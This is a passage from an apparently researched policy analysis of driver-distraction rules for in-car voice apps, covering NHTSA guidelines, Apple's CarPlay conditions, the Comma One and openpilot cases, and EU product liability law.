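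NHTSA took comments on the second phase until February 2017, but it does not appear to have issued a final version. Spoken conversation, the main function of an app like DashVox, belongs to the third phase.

In 2013, NHTSA said it chose guidelines over a binding standard because distraction needed more research, the technology was changing fast, and the agency lacked the data to estimate what a regulation would achieve. It added that a repeatable test is hard to write because drivers differ so much.

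The National Safety Council, a safety charity, urged NHTSA to address mental distraction in the second phase rather than later. NHTSA (2016) replied that studies consistently link visual-manual tasks to a much higher crash risk, while the research on mental distraction is less conclusive. Starting with visual-manual tasks was sensible, given how much studies disagree about the link between talking and crashes. But it means that a developer who removes the glances and button presses also removes everything NHTSA's tests measure.

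### What NHTSA proposed for phones

Device use by drivers was growing when NHTSA wrote the proposal. Observers at US intersections saw 0.6% of drivers handling a device in 2009 and 2.2% in 2015. Phone use was a factor in 385 fatal crashes in 2014, which killed 404 people.

The proposal defines a portable device as any powered device that a driver is likely to bring on a trip and use at the wheel. This includes smartwatches, so the proposal would cover both the phone and watch versions of DashVox. An aftermarket device is one installed after the car leaves the factory, such as a replacement stereo with a screen. NHTSA proposed the same criteria for aftermarket devices as for built-in systems, because the driver looks at and reaches for the same part of the dashboard.

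NHTSA needed a new approach for phones because people also use them outside cars. Its first choice was *pairing*, in which the driver connects the phone to the car and operates it through the car's screen and controls. The phone's screen would lock, except for emergency calls and alerts. A car that met the 2013 guidelines would then block unsuitable phone tasks. CarPlay is a form of pairing.

For drivers who can't or won't pair their phones, NHTSA proposed a *Driver Mode*, a simplified interface that would block:

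- typing messages or web addresses
- video, and most pictures other than maps
- text that scrolls by itself
- text from books, articles, web pages, social media, advertisements and messages
- any other task that fails the glance tests

Ideally the phone would switch to this mode automatically, but it would first have to tell a driver from a passenger. At a public meeting in 2014, companies showed NHTSA three ways to do this. One used transmitters that divide the cabin into zones, and another used seat sensors that detect which occupant is holding the phone. The third gave the user a short puzzle that a passenger can solve in the time allowed but a driver almost never can. NHTSA thought the technology still needed refining, so it would also temporarily accept a mode that the driver turns on by hand.

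The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers objected that the only acceptable Driver Mode was a switched-off phone, and that a mode drivers must choose to turn on wasn't realistic. Carmakers gain when drivers use the car's screen instead of the phone's, but the objection is still good, because the drivers most inclined to use a phone at the wheel are probably the least likely to turn on a mode that restricts it.

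NHTSA would have tested unpaired phones only in a mount. It acknowledged that some people drive with the phone in one hand, but did not think a repeatable test of that was possible or desirable. It also left out the spoken part of any interface, but noted that voice systems usually have buttons and text too, which the guidelines would cover.

According to the proposal, even full conformance "does not mean that the device is safe to use while driving". The driver remains responsible for using it safely and for obeying state laws on texting and hand-held phones.

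### Authority over apps

Of the eight organisations that sent comments after the 2014 meeting, only CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, opposed the plan. It argued that NHTSA had no authority to issue even voluntary guidelines for portable devices. It also argued that the criteria for cars wouldn't work for phones, partly because so many companies influence what a phone does. In its view, the driving-mode apps already on sale proved that the industry didn't need guidelines.

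NHTSA answered that federal law directs it to research vehicle safety and to cooperate with private industry on road safety, and that publishing recommendations does both. In a footnote, it asserted that it could also regulate portable devices and apps to the extent that they function as "motor vehicle equipment", but added that it had no plans to do so. It didn't explain there how to tell when an app functions as vehicle equipment. An app with a version built for the car's screen is presumably more likely to qualify than a notes app that someone opens in the car.

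The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics makers, also questioned the agency's authority. It had set up a group to write the industry's own best practices, but the group abandoned that work over liability concerns and instead published a catalogue of existing safety products in January 2015. Small developers therefore had neither an industry standard nor a federal one.

NHTSA observed that companies making phones, apps and add-on devices generally have no expertise in vehicle safety. It proposed to answer written questions about its guidelines and publish the replies, and to test a selection of devices and apps itself. These companies would have benefited most from either step, and a lone developer could have learned from both without paying for a driving simulator.

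### The European Statement of Principles

The European Commission's *European Statement of Principles* on in-vehicle information systems covers portable ("nomadic") devices such as phones, as well as factory and aftermarket equipment. It first appeared in 1999, and the Commission revised it in 2006 and again in 2008, as Recommendation 2008/653/EC. Like NHTSA's guidelines, it is not binding.

The Commission asks makers to present information that a driver can take in with a few brief glances, and to let the driver keep at least one hand on the wheel. The driver should set the pace of the interaction and be able to break off and resume. While the car is moving, the device should hide visual content that is unrelated to driving and likely to distract the driver significantly. The instructions should make clear which functions the maker intends for use while driving.

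These are sound principles, but "a few brief glances" is too vague for a product to clearly fail. Two developers could look at the same screen and reach opposite conclusions in good faith. NHTSA's 12-second figure may be somewhat arbitrary, but a tester can measure whether a product meets it.

### Apple's conditions for the car's screen

Apple can enforce its rules because an app needs Apple's permission, called an *entitlement*, to appear on a CarPlay screen. For years Apple kept other companies' voice assistants out. Its *CarPlay App Programming Guide* (2022) required all voice interaction to go through Siri, except in navigation apps, and barred developers from ever showing the content of messages, texts or emails.

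On 9 February 2026, Apple updated the guide and added a category for "voice-based conversational apps", allowed from iOS 26.4 onwards. The main conditions, according to AppleInsider (2026), are that the app opens directly into voice, answers requests and carries out actions, uses at most three levels of screens (including the first), and releases the car's audio when the conversation ends. It also shouldn't show text or images in its responses, according to T3's *Apple CarPlay update could make your car a lot more chatty*.

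Apple's software enforces some of this automatically. An app that uses a screen template outside its category's approved list produces an error. Apple sets the font size and the size of the areas a driver can touch, and the developer supplies the content.

Other conditions depend on Apple's judgement, and Apple doesn't seem to apply them all strictly. For example, according to OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT in CarPlay*, ChatGPT opens on a list of chats and goes straight to voice only if the user has already changed a setting on the phone.

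Apple has also loosened its CarPlay rules quickly. From iOS 27, every category of CarPlay app can use the voice screen, which may show a short prompt, an animated icon and up to two action buttons. In Apple's developer talk *Rev up your CarPlay app* (2026), an engineer recommends using sounds to tell the driver that the app is connecting or preparing a reply. The sounds should reduce glances, but the talk includes no measurements of drivers using the voice screen.

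These apps are not supposed to control the vehicle. Baker (2026), in *From Projection to Orchestration*, expects Apple's limits to prevent them from doing so, and OpenAI confirms that ChatGPT in CarPlay can't control the car or affect other apps such as Mail or Slack. But neither NHTSA's guidelines nor the published accounts of Apple's CarPlay rules cover DashVox's other hazard, a harmful command run on the user's computer.

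### Whether Apple asks for evidence of safety

In June 2026, a developer asked Apple what it looks for when approving a task-focused voice assistant and whether it has specific expectations about driving safety. In Apple's *Entitlement review and monetization*, an employee replied that the features should be meaningful to use while driving, and that the app shouldn't require people to handle their iPhone or tell them to pick it up to unlock a paid feature. He referred the developer to the guide for details.

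The request form seems to call for a description, not for results. Radio Base, which makes apps for radio stations, gives its clients text to paste into the field "Tell us about your app". The text says that the station's listeners commute and travel, that the station cares about its apps, and that Radio Base already has an entitlement. A second field is for the CarPlay features the developer plans to add.

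None of these accounts mentions a test with drivers, a crash record or hours of use. Apple may well try out apps before it approves them, and a reviewer could catch a cluttered screen that way, but that would be a check on the design. AppleInsider writes that the process ensures agents operate within Apple's "safety and design standards", which is accurate only if the safety standards are the same as the design standards.

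An app can also talk to a driver without the entitlement. On Apple's developer forum in autumn 2026, the makers of Alchemy, a leadership coaching app, wrote that they had requested the voice entitlement and planned to build a CarPlay screen. They said their spoken coaching sessions already worked well through the car's speakers and microphone, even with the phone locked, and many users held them while driving. CarPlay displayed only an orange light showing that the microphone was on. The entitlement therefore controls what appears on the car's display, but a developer whom Apple turned down could still offer drivers spoken conversations.

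### Notices to the driver

Companies that put assistants on the car's screen also publish safety notices. OpenAI tells people to use their device only "when allowed by law and when conditions permit safe use", and Microsoft tells people to use its Copilot assistant only "when it's safe and legal to do so". Both advise setting up the app before driving and not interacting with the device while the car is moving.

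Some of this advice is useful, since a driver who sets up the app in the driveway has less to do on the road. But Microsoft also promises on its page that people can hold voice conversations "safely while you drive", and suggests preparing for meetings or catching up on emails. A reader could reasonably take that as an assurance that the activity is safe, and assume the notice further down the page covers the exceptions.

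The notices leave drivers to judge when use is safe, but Horrey and colleagues found that drivers judge their own distraction poorly. A small developer can copy such a notice in a minute, and it gives no evidence that the app is safe or unsafe.

### A row of reply text

DashVox added a row of text to its CarPlay screen to show the agent's latest reply, and each set of rules would treat that row differently.

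NHTSA's guidelines would block a coding agent's reply if it counts as a text-based message. The block would apply to replies of any length, and it would apply even at a red light, because NHTSA treats a car with an automatic gearbox as "driving" whenever the engine is on and the car isn't in Park. The agency wrote its list of what to block years before people exchanged messages with coding agents, so it is unclear whether an agent's reply is a message or some other kind of text.

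If the text is of some other kind, the glance tests limit how much of it the app may show. In the theory behind NHTSA's goggles test, a driver spends the first half-second of a two-second glance moving their eyes from the road to the screen. Six such glances use up the 12-second limit and leave nine seconds for reading. At four words a second, that is enough for 36 words, so a short summary of a finished coding job could pass.

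The limit applies to each task separately. A driver who read 20 such summaries in an hour would look away from the road for four minutes in total, but each summary would be within the limit. NHTSA recognises that a mildly distracting task can become as risky as a harder one if a driver does it often enough, but its tests have no limit per hour or per trip.

The glance limits also allow an occasional very long glance. Richard Young, whose reanalysis of the SHRP 2 recordings lowered the estimated risk of talking on the phone, told NHTSA this before it issued the 2013 guidelines. A driver could look at a screen six times for one second and once for six seconds, and still meet all three limits. At 65 mph, the car would travel about 570 feet during the long glance. Young wanted an additional test of whether drivers notice and respond to events, which is roughly what the Detection Response Task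 measures. NHTSA agreed that its criteria didn't fully solve the problem and that tasks with short bursts of heavy mental load could pass, but it didn't add the test.

The European principles would probably allow a row of five words but not a full paragraph, and there is no clear boundary between the two.

Apple's rule against text in responses is the strictest of the three. In Apple's *Clarification and disambiguation in voice-only mode*, a developer asks whether an assistant may use anything besides speech to clarify a request. An Apple engineer answers that the voice screen can show text for predefined states, including clarification. An app could therefore display "Which project?", since the developer wrote those words in advance. A reply an agent has just composed isn't predefined, so the DashVox row seems to be what the rule is meant to prevent. Apple may have admitted DashVox in a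 different category, or it may be as flexible about this rule as it is about ChatGPT's opening screen.

None of these limits applies when the app reads the same reply aloud. A developer could remove the row to satisfy Apple, have the app speak for two minutes instead, and pass every glance test because the driver never looks at the screen.

### Why clean records carry so little weight

Carmakers have made a version of the builder's argument to NHTSA. When the agency proposed its 12-second limit, Volkswagen objected that neither crash data nor customer complaints justified anything stricter than the industry's own 20-second limit. Ford objected on similar grounds, citing crash data and recordings of real driving, and Toyota wanted proof that the change would improve safety. These companies could draw on whole fleets of customers' cars, which provide a far larger record than any builder's commute.

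NHTSA kept the 12-second limit on the total time drivers look away from the road during a task. It relied on evidence that risk rises the longer drivers look away, and it used tuning a car radio by hand as a benchmark because society already tolerates it. About 85% of drivers can tune a radio with no more than 12 seconds of looking away, so NHTSA reasoned that a new task shouldn't need more. It didn't claim to know how many crashes a 15-second task would cause, and it acknowledged that nobody agrees on how much distraction is too much in absolute terms.

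Others thought this too lenient. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, wanted NHTSA to promote only devices that improve safety or at least don't measurably increase risk. NHTSA replied that such a strict rule could backfire, because drivers with nothing to occupy them may become drowsy, and drivers without a navigation system may go back to paper maps. Its benchmark is therefore a compromise. A task that passes is about as demanding on the eyes as tuning a radio, so it may still add some risk.

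NHTSA's guidelines have no equivalent of the proven-in-use rules for electronic components. A builder with 400 hours of incident-free field testing would need the same 24 test drivers as a builder with none. Apple's form, as developers describe it, has no place to enter those hours.

There is a practical reason for this besides the statistics. A reviewer can count an app's screens in a few minutes, and two dozen people can take a glance test before the product is on sale. A meaningful crash record would take years to build and put drivers at risk in the meantime. But this approach works only for features that someone has written a limit or a test for. Nobody has done that for a spoken conversation with an agent, so a developer can release a voice app for drivers with no evidence about its mental demands beyond his own use of it while commuting.

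## Who has to show that a device is safe

In the United States, a developer can sell a voice app for drivers without first proving that it is safe. The *burden of proof* is the duty to produce convincing evidence on a disputed point, and whoever has it loses if the evidence is too weak. The burden therefore often decides disputes about rare failures. For example, 400 hours without an incident can't prove a builder's claim that his app leaves the crash rate unchanged or a critic's claim that it doubles the rate.

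### What NHTSA can demand

A drug company must convince a regulator before it sells a new medicine, but vehicle equipment needs no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own products as meeting any applicable federal safety standard, and NHTSA mostly acts afterwards. It can issue a *special order*, a demand for information that a company must answer or face a fine. If it finds a safety-related defect, it can order a recall.

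In an enforcement bulletin, NHTSA (2016) explained that a defect can be established by counting failures or by identifying the cause of a hazard. When failures are counted, courts look for a "significant number", which only has to be more than trivial and can be a small share of the products sold. They also consider how often similar products fail, how much the part matters to safe driving and how badly people could be hurt. If engineers know why a program creates a hazard, NHTSA considers the program defective even if it has never failed in use. A builder's clean record helps little in either case, because his hours of testing add almost nothing to a count taken from thousands of users, and no count is needed when the cause is known.

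NHTSA also expects manufacturers to plan for foreseeable misuse, and warned that a design may pose an unreasonable risk if it doesn't guard against "reasonably foreseeable driver distraction or error". A voice app that works as its developer intended could therefore still be defective if it counts as vehicle equipment. The bulletin covers aftermarket software, but NHTSA put off explaining when a portable app counts as a vehicle accessory.

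### The Comma One

In September 2016 George Hotz, a programmer famous for unlocking the iPhone at 17, announced a driver-assistance kit called the Comma One. His small company, Comma.ai, planned to start selling it before the end of the year for $999, plus $24 a month for software updates. The box replaced the rear-view mirror in certain Hondas and Acuras. It sent commands over the car's electronic network to keep the car in its lane and at a distance from the vehicle ahead.

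The company publicly defended the device's safety mainly with promises about its design. *Comma.ai Cancels Comma One Semi-Autonomous Driving Kit* (Crowe, 2016) reprints in full a blog post of 20 October that gave two "safety guarantees". The driver could take back control at once by pressing either pedal or the cancel button, and the device could not steer, accelerate or brake beyond the limits of Honda's own system. According to Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety*, Hotz added in a phone call that the wheel would turn slowly enough for the driver to correct it. The blog post gave no test results, miles driven or number of failures.

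On one of Hotz's demonstration rides, with two Reuters reporters, the device lost its connection to the sensors that locate other cars, and he had to leave the road to restart the car and the device. The car also had trouble steering itself onto freeway ramps, so he had to grab the wheel (Lienert and Somerville, 2016, *Comma.ai drops self-driving device after warning from U.S. regulators*). Hotz reasonably blamed an early prototype, but two faults in a single ride suggest that they weren't rare.

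In a letter to George Hotz on 27 October, NHTSA said it was "insufficient to assert" that his Comma One left the driver's responsibilities unchanged, because some drivers would very probably use the device beyond its intended purpose. The agency was also concerned that installing it could impair the car's existing safety systems, according to Jalopnik's *Hacker GeoHotz Kills $999 Comma One Self-Driving Car Kit*. It strongly encouraged Hotz to delay the launch until he could ensure that the device was safe.

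The objection was sound. A pedal that switches the system off protects drivers only if they notice in time that they need to press it, and neither guarantee was evidence that they would.

The letter came with a special order containing 15 questions, which Tatarevic prints in full in *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel*.

| What NHTSA wanted to know | Questions |
|---|---|
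| What the device does, how people install and use it, and which cars it supports | 1–3, 7 |
| The conditions in which the company believes it is safe | 4 |
| The testing or analysis behind that belief | 5 |
| Safeguards, side effects on the car, and what happens in an unsupported car | 6, 8, 9 |
| Effects on compliance with federal standards, including the one for mirrors | 10–12 |
| Sales and shipping dates | 13, 14 |
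| Anything else that supports its safety | 15 |

Questions 4 and 5 are the most relevant to a builder's field test. Comma had to list the roads, regions, speeds, traffic and weather in which the device was safe, state what the driver had to do, and explain how it knew. A builder who had tested a device only on his commute could answer in two sentences, and his answer would show how few conditions he had covered.

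Hotz had until 10 November to reply under oath, and the company faced a fine of up to $21,000 a day if he didn't. Its $3.1 million of seed money would have covered about five months of fines at that rate. On 28 October he cancelled the product, writing on Twitter that he preferred "building amazing tech" to "dealing with regulators and lawyers".

### A fair request or a cost for small firms

Tatarevic thought Hotz could have answered all 15 questions in a day, partly from the logs of his test car. Jalopnik also found the questions reasonable, and the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* (2016) described most of them as "fairly pedestrian". A company about to sell a device that steers a car should already have installation instructions, a list of supported models and some account of its testing.

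Brad Templeton, a consultant on self-driving cars, took the opposite view in Robohub's *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA* (2016). He argued that regulation tends to favour big companies, which have compliance departments and can test far more than a start-up can. He compared young companies to 16-year-old drivers, who are dangerous but are allowed on the road because they can't improve any other way. He noted that much of NHTSA's letter would also apply to Tesla. Lienert and Somerville similarly point out that many carmakers tell drivers they remain responsible, the same assurance that NHTSA rejected when Comma gave it.

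Templeton also imagined a choice between a conventional program with one safety incident per 100,000 miles and a neural network that nobody fully understands, with one per 150,000. He thought it wasn't obvious which should be on the road. But a tester would first have to drive each system about 12 million miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between those rates. No company of Comma's size could have done that in 2016. If NHTSA had demanded statistical proof of safety before the sale, Templeton's criticism would have been hard to answer.

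The special order demanded much less. Comma only had to describe the testing it had done, and the order set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate. The main difficulty for a small firm was not knowing what would follow from a weak answer. According to Reuters' *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), NHTSA had warned that it could prohibit the sale if it found the device defective. But it hadn't said how much testing would be enough. The request was reasonable, though a published standard would have made it less frightening.

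Large companies like Tesla also get such demands, though they have staff to answer them. In *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), NHTSA told Tesla that it was investigating why the company had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened.

### How the software reached drivers anyway

In November 2016, Hotz released the driving software for free under the name openpilot, along with its source code and plans for a phone-based device that owners could build themselves. The company later sold hardware on which buyers install openpilot, or someone else's version of it, by typing in a web address. The device uses a camera to watch the driver and gives a warning if the driver seems distracted or asleep.

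*This Man Wants To Open Source Your Car* (Zaleski, 2017) reports that Hotz counted 73 openpilot drivers by August 2017. Hotz's company had collected more than a million miles of driving data, but some of it came from a dash-cam app that over a thousand people used while driving normally. Those miles helped train the software, but they did not test openpilot, because a person was driving.

Comma now advertises more than 414 million miles driven in over 30,000 cars, about 34,500 times the builder's year of commuting. In 2020 Consumer Reports, an independent testing organisation, scored Comma's product above driver-assistance systems from Tesla, Cadillac and Ford.

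On 21 September 2026, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of openpilot and three generations of Comma's devices, about 30,000 units in all. Lambert (2026) reports in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* that the agency knew of five crashes into stopped or slow-moving vehicles in the same lane. Two of the crashes killed three people in total, and four injured 11 others. NHTSA has confirmed that the system was on or engaged during more than one of the crashes, and suspects that it may not have detected the vehicles or responded to them adequately.

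A preliminary evaluation does not establish that the product is defective. *三人死亡，这家想做自动驾驶界“安卓”的公司被查* (2026), a report in the Chinese car-industry magazine 汽车商业评论, points out that a device can be switched on without controlling the car.

The company knew about the weakness. Its website warns that stationary vehicles can affect openpilot's performance and that the software limits how hard it can brake, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026). In 2016, Comma presented a similar limit as a safety guarantee. The limit protects against sudden, needless braking, but it also leaves more of an emergency stop to the driver, who may have stopped paying attention.

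Comma tells drivers to stay alert and ready to take over, but it also advertises "hands free driving for the car you already have" and software that "can drive for hours without intervention". NHTSA quoted both phrases when it opened the investigation. These claims make it harder for Comma to argue that it couldn't have foreseen inattentive drivers.

### What pooled records add and what they lack

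Only a pooled record could have revealed this pattern. There were five such crashes among about 30,000 devices, or roughly one for every 6,000 owners. Nearly every owner could truthfully say they had never had one, and a builder testing a single device would almost certainly have said the same.

The mileage is much less useful for showing that openpilot is safe. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would cause about 4.5 deaths in 414 million miles. NHTSA's list contains three, but the mileage includes driving with the system disengaged. Comma once put the engaged share at 56%, and if that still holds, the expected number of deaths falls to 2.5, below the three listed. It would probably fall further if owners mostly use the system on freeways, which have fewer deaths per mile than other roads.

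The count of deaths may also be too low. NHTSA's list covers only one type of crash, and only those the agency has heard about. It learned of these five from crash reports that companies must file, a consumer complaint and contacts with police. Even a large carmaker can miss a fatal crash. Ford learned of one in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia a month later, when federal investigators called, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford was already collecting data from its cars but had not designed that system to send crash data.

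The total also combines many versions of the product. Comma has repeatedly changed the hardware and software, and anyone can publish a modified copy of openpilot, known as a fork. IT之家 reports that in February 2026, a Toyota RAV4 running a fork called FrogPilot hit an empty police car stopped with its warning lights on in Louisiana, and two people in the Toyota's back seat died. Comma can't test every change that other people make, and the miles driven with its own version may not show whether a fork is safe.

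To estimate the risk of this kind of crash, investigators would need to know how often openpilot came up behind a stopped vehicle, which version was running, whether it was engaged, and how often the driver had to brake. They would also need comparable figures for similar cars without openpilot. The advertised mileage includes none of this information. A voice-app developer who adds up his users' hours would have the same problem, and would find it even harder to learn about crashes because his app isn't connected to the car's brakes or airbags.

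### When nobody needs a crash record

NHTSA needed far less evidence to act against the Autopilot Buddy, a device whose only real purpose was to defeat a safeguard. Tesla's Autopilot warns drivers who take their hands off the steering wheel, and the sellers marketed the Buddy as a "nag reduction device" that stopped the warnings. In its *CONSUMER ADVISORY* (2018), NHTSA announced on 19 June that it had ordered the company to stop marketing, selling and distributing the device in the United States, and to certify by 29 June that it had done so.

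The advisory cites no crashes. The danger came from what the device did, so a thousand hours of accident-free driving by the seller would not have answered the complaint. The company said the product was for "closed track use only", according to Car Throttle's *‘Autopilot Cheat’ Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018). That excuse was weak, since drivers have little use for Autopilot on a race track. The company later listed the product as discontinued.

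The Comma One was harder to judge than the Buddy because it might have made driving safer or more dangerous, and only evidence could show which. A voice app for agents has the same uncertainty, so its developer can't expect regulators to judge it from its design alone, as they could with the Buddy.

### The European Union's new liability law

Product liability law decides who pays after a product has hurt someone. The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 law and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were not at fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The directive explicitly covers software, including AI.

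An injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that he suffered damage and that the defect caused it. But the directive tells courts to presume a defect if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

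A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the injured person has shown that they are likely. HLC's *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that manufacturers can rebut any of these presumptions.

A driver who crashed while talking to a coding agent might not benefit from the three listed presumptions, because the app may have worked perfectly and the European principles on driver distraction are not binding. He would probably have to rely on the rule about complexity, and studies of drivers' missed signals could be useful evidence there. A builder who kept no records would have no test data to hand over, but also none to rebut the presumption.

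The directive covers the command hazard less well. People can claim for destroyed data unless they use it for professional purposes. Someone who loses family photographs to a mistaken deletion could have a claim, but a programmer who loses a week's work for his employer could not.

The directive exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a fork of openpilot and earns nothing from it would probably qualify. Comma's position is less clear because the company gives the software away but sells the device that runs it. A court might well treat the two as one commercial product. An app that is free to download doesn't qualify for the exemption unless its code is also open source.

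The directive entered into force on 8 December 2024, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the old rules, although a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). That could happen soon for an app that changes every few weeks. By June 2026, several countries, including Germany and Finland, had published draft laws. If a country misses the deadline, injured people generally can't use the directive against a private company until the national law changes.

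A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. Showing that he didn't notice the defect himself is not enough. If a simulator study with two dozen drivers could have revealed that an app was dangerously distracting, its builder couldn't defend himself by saying that he had used it for a year without incident.
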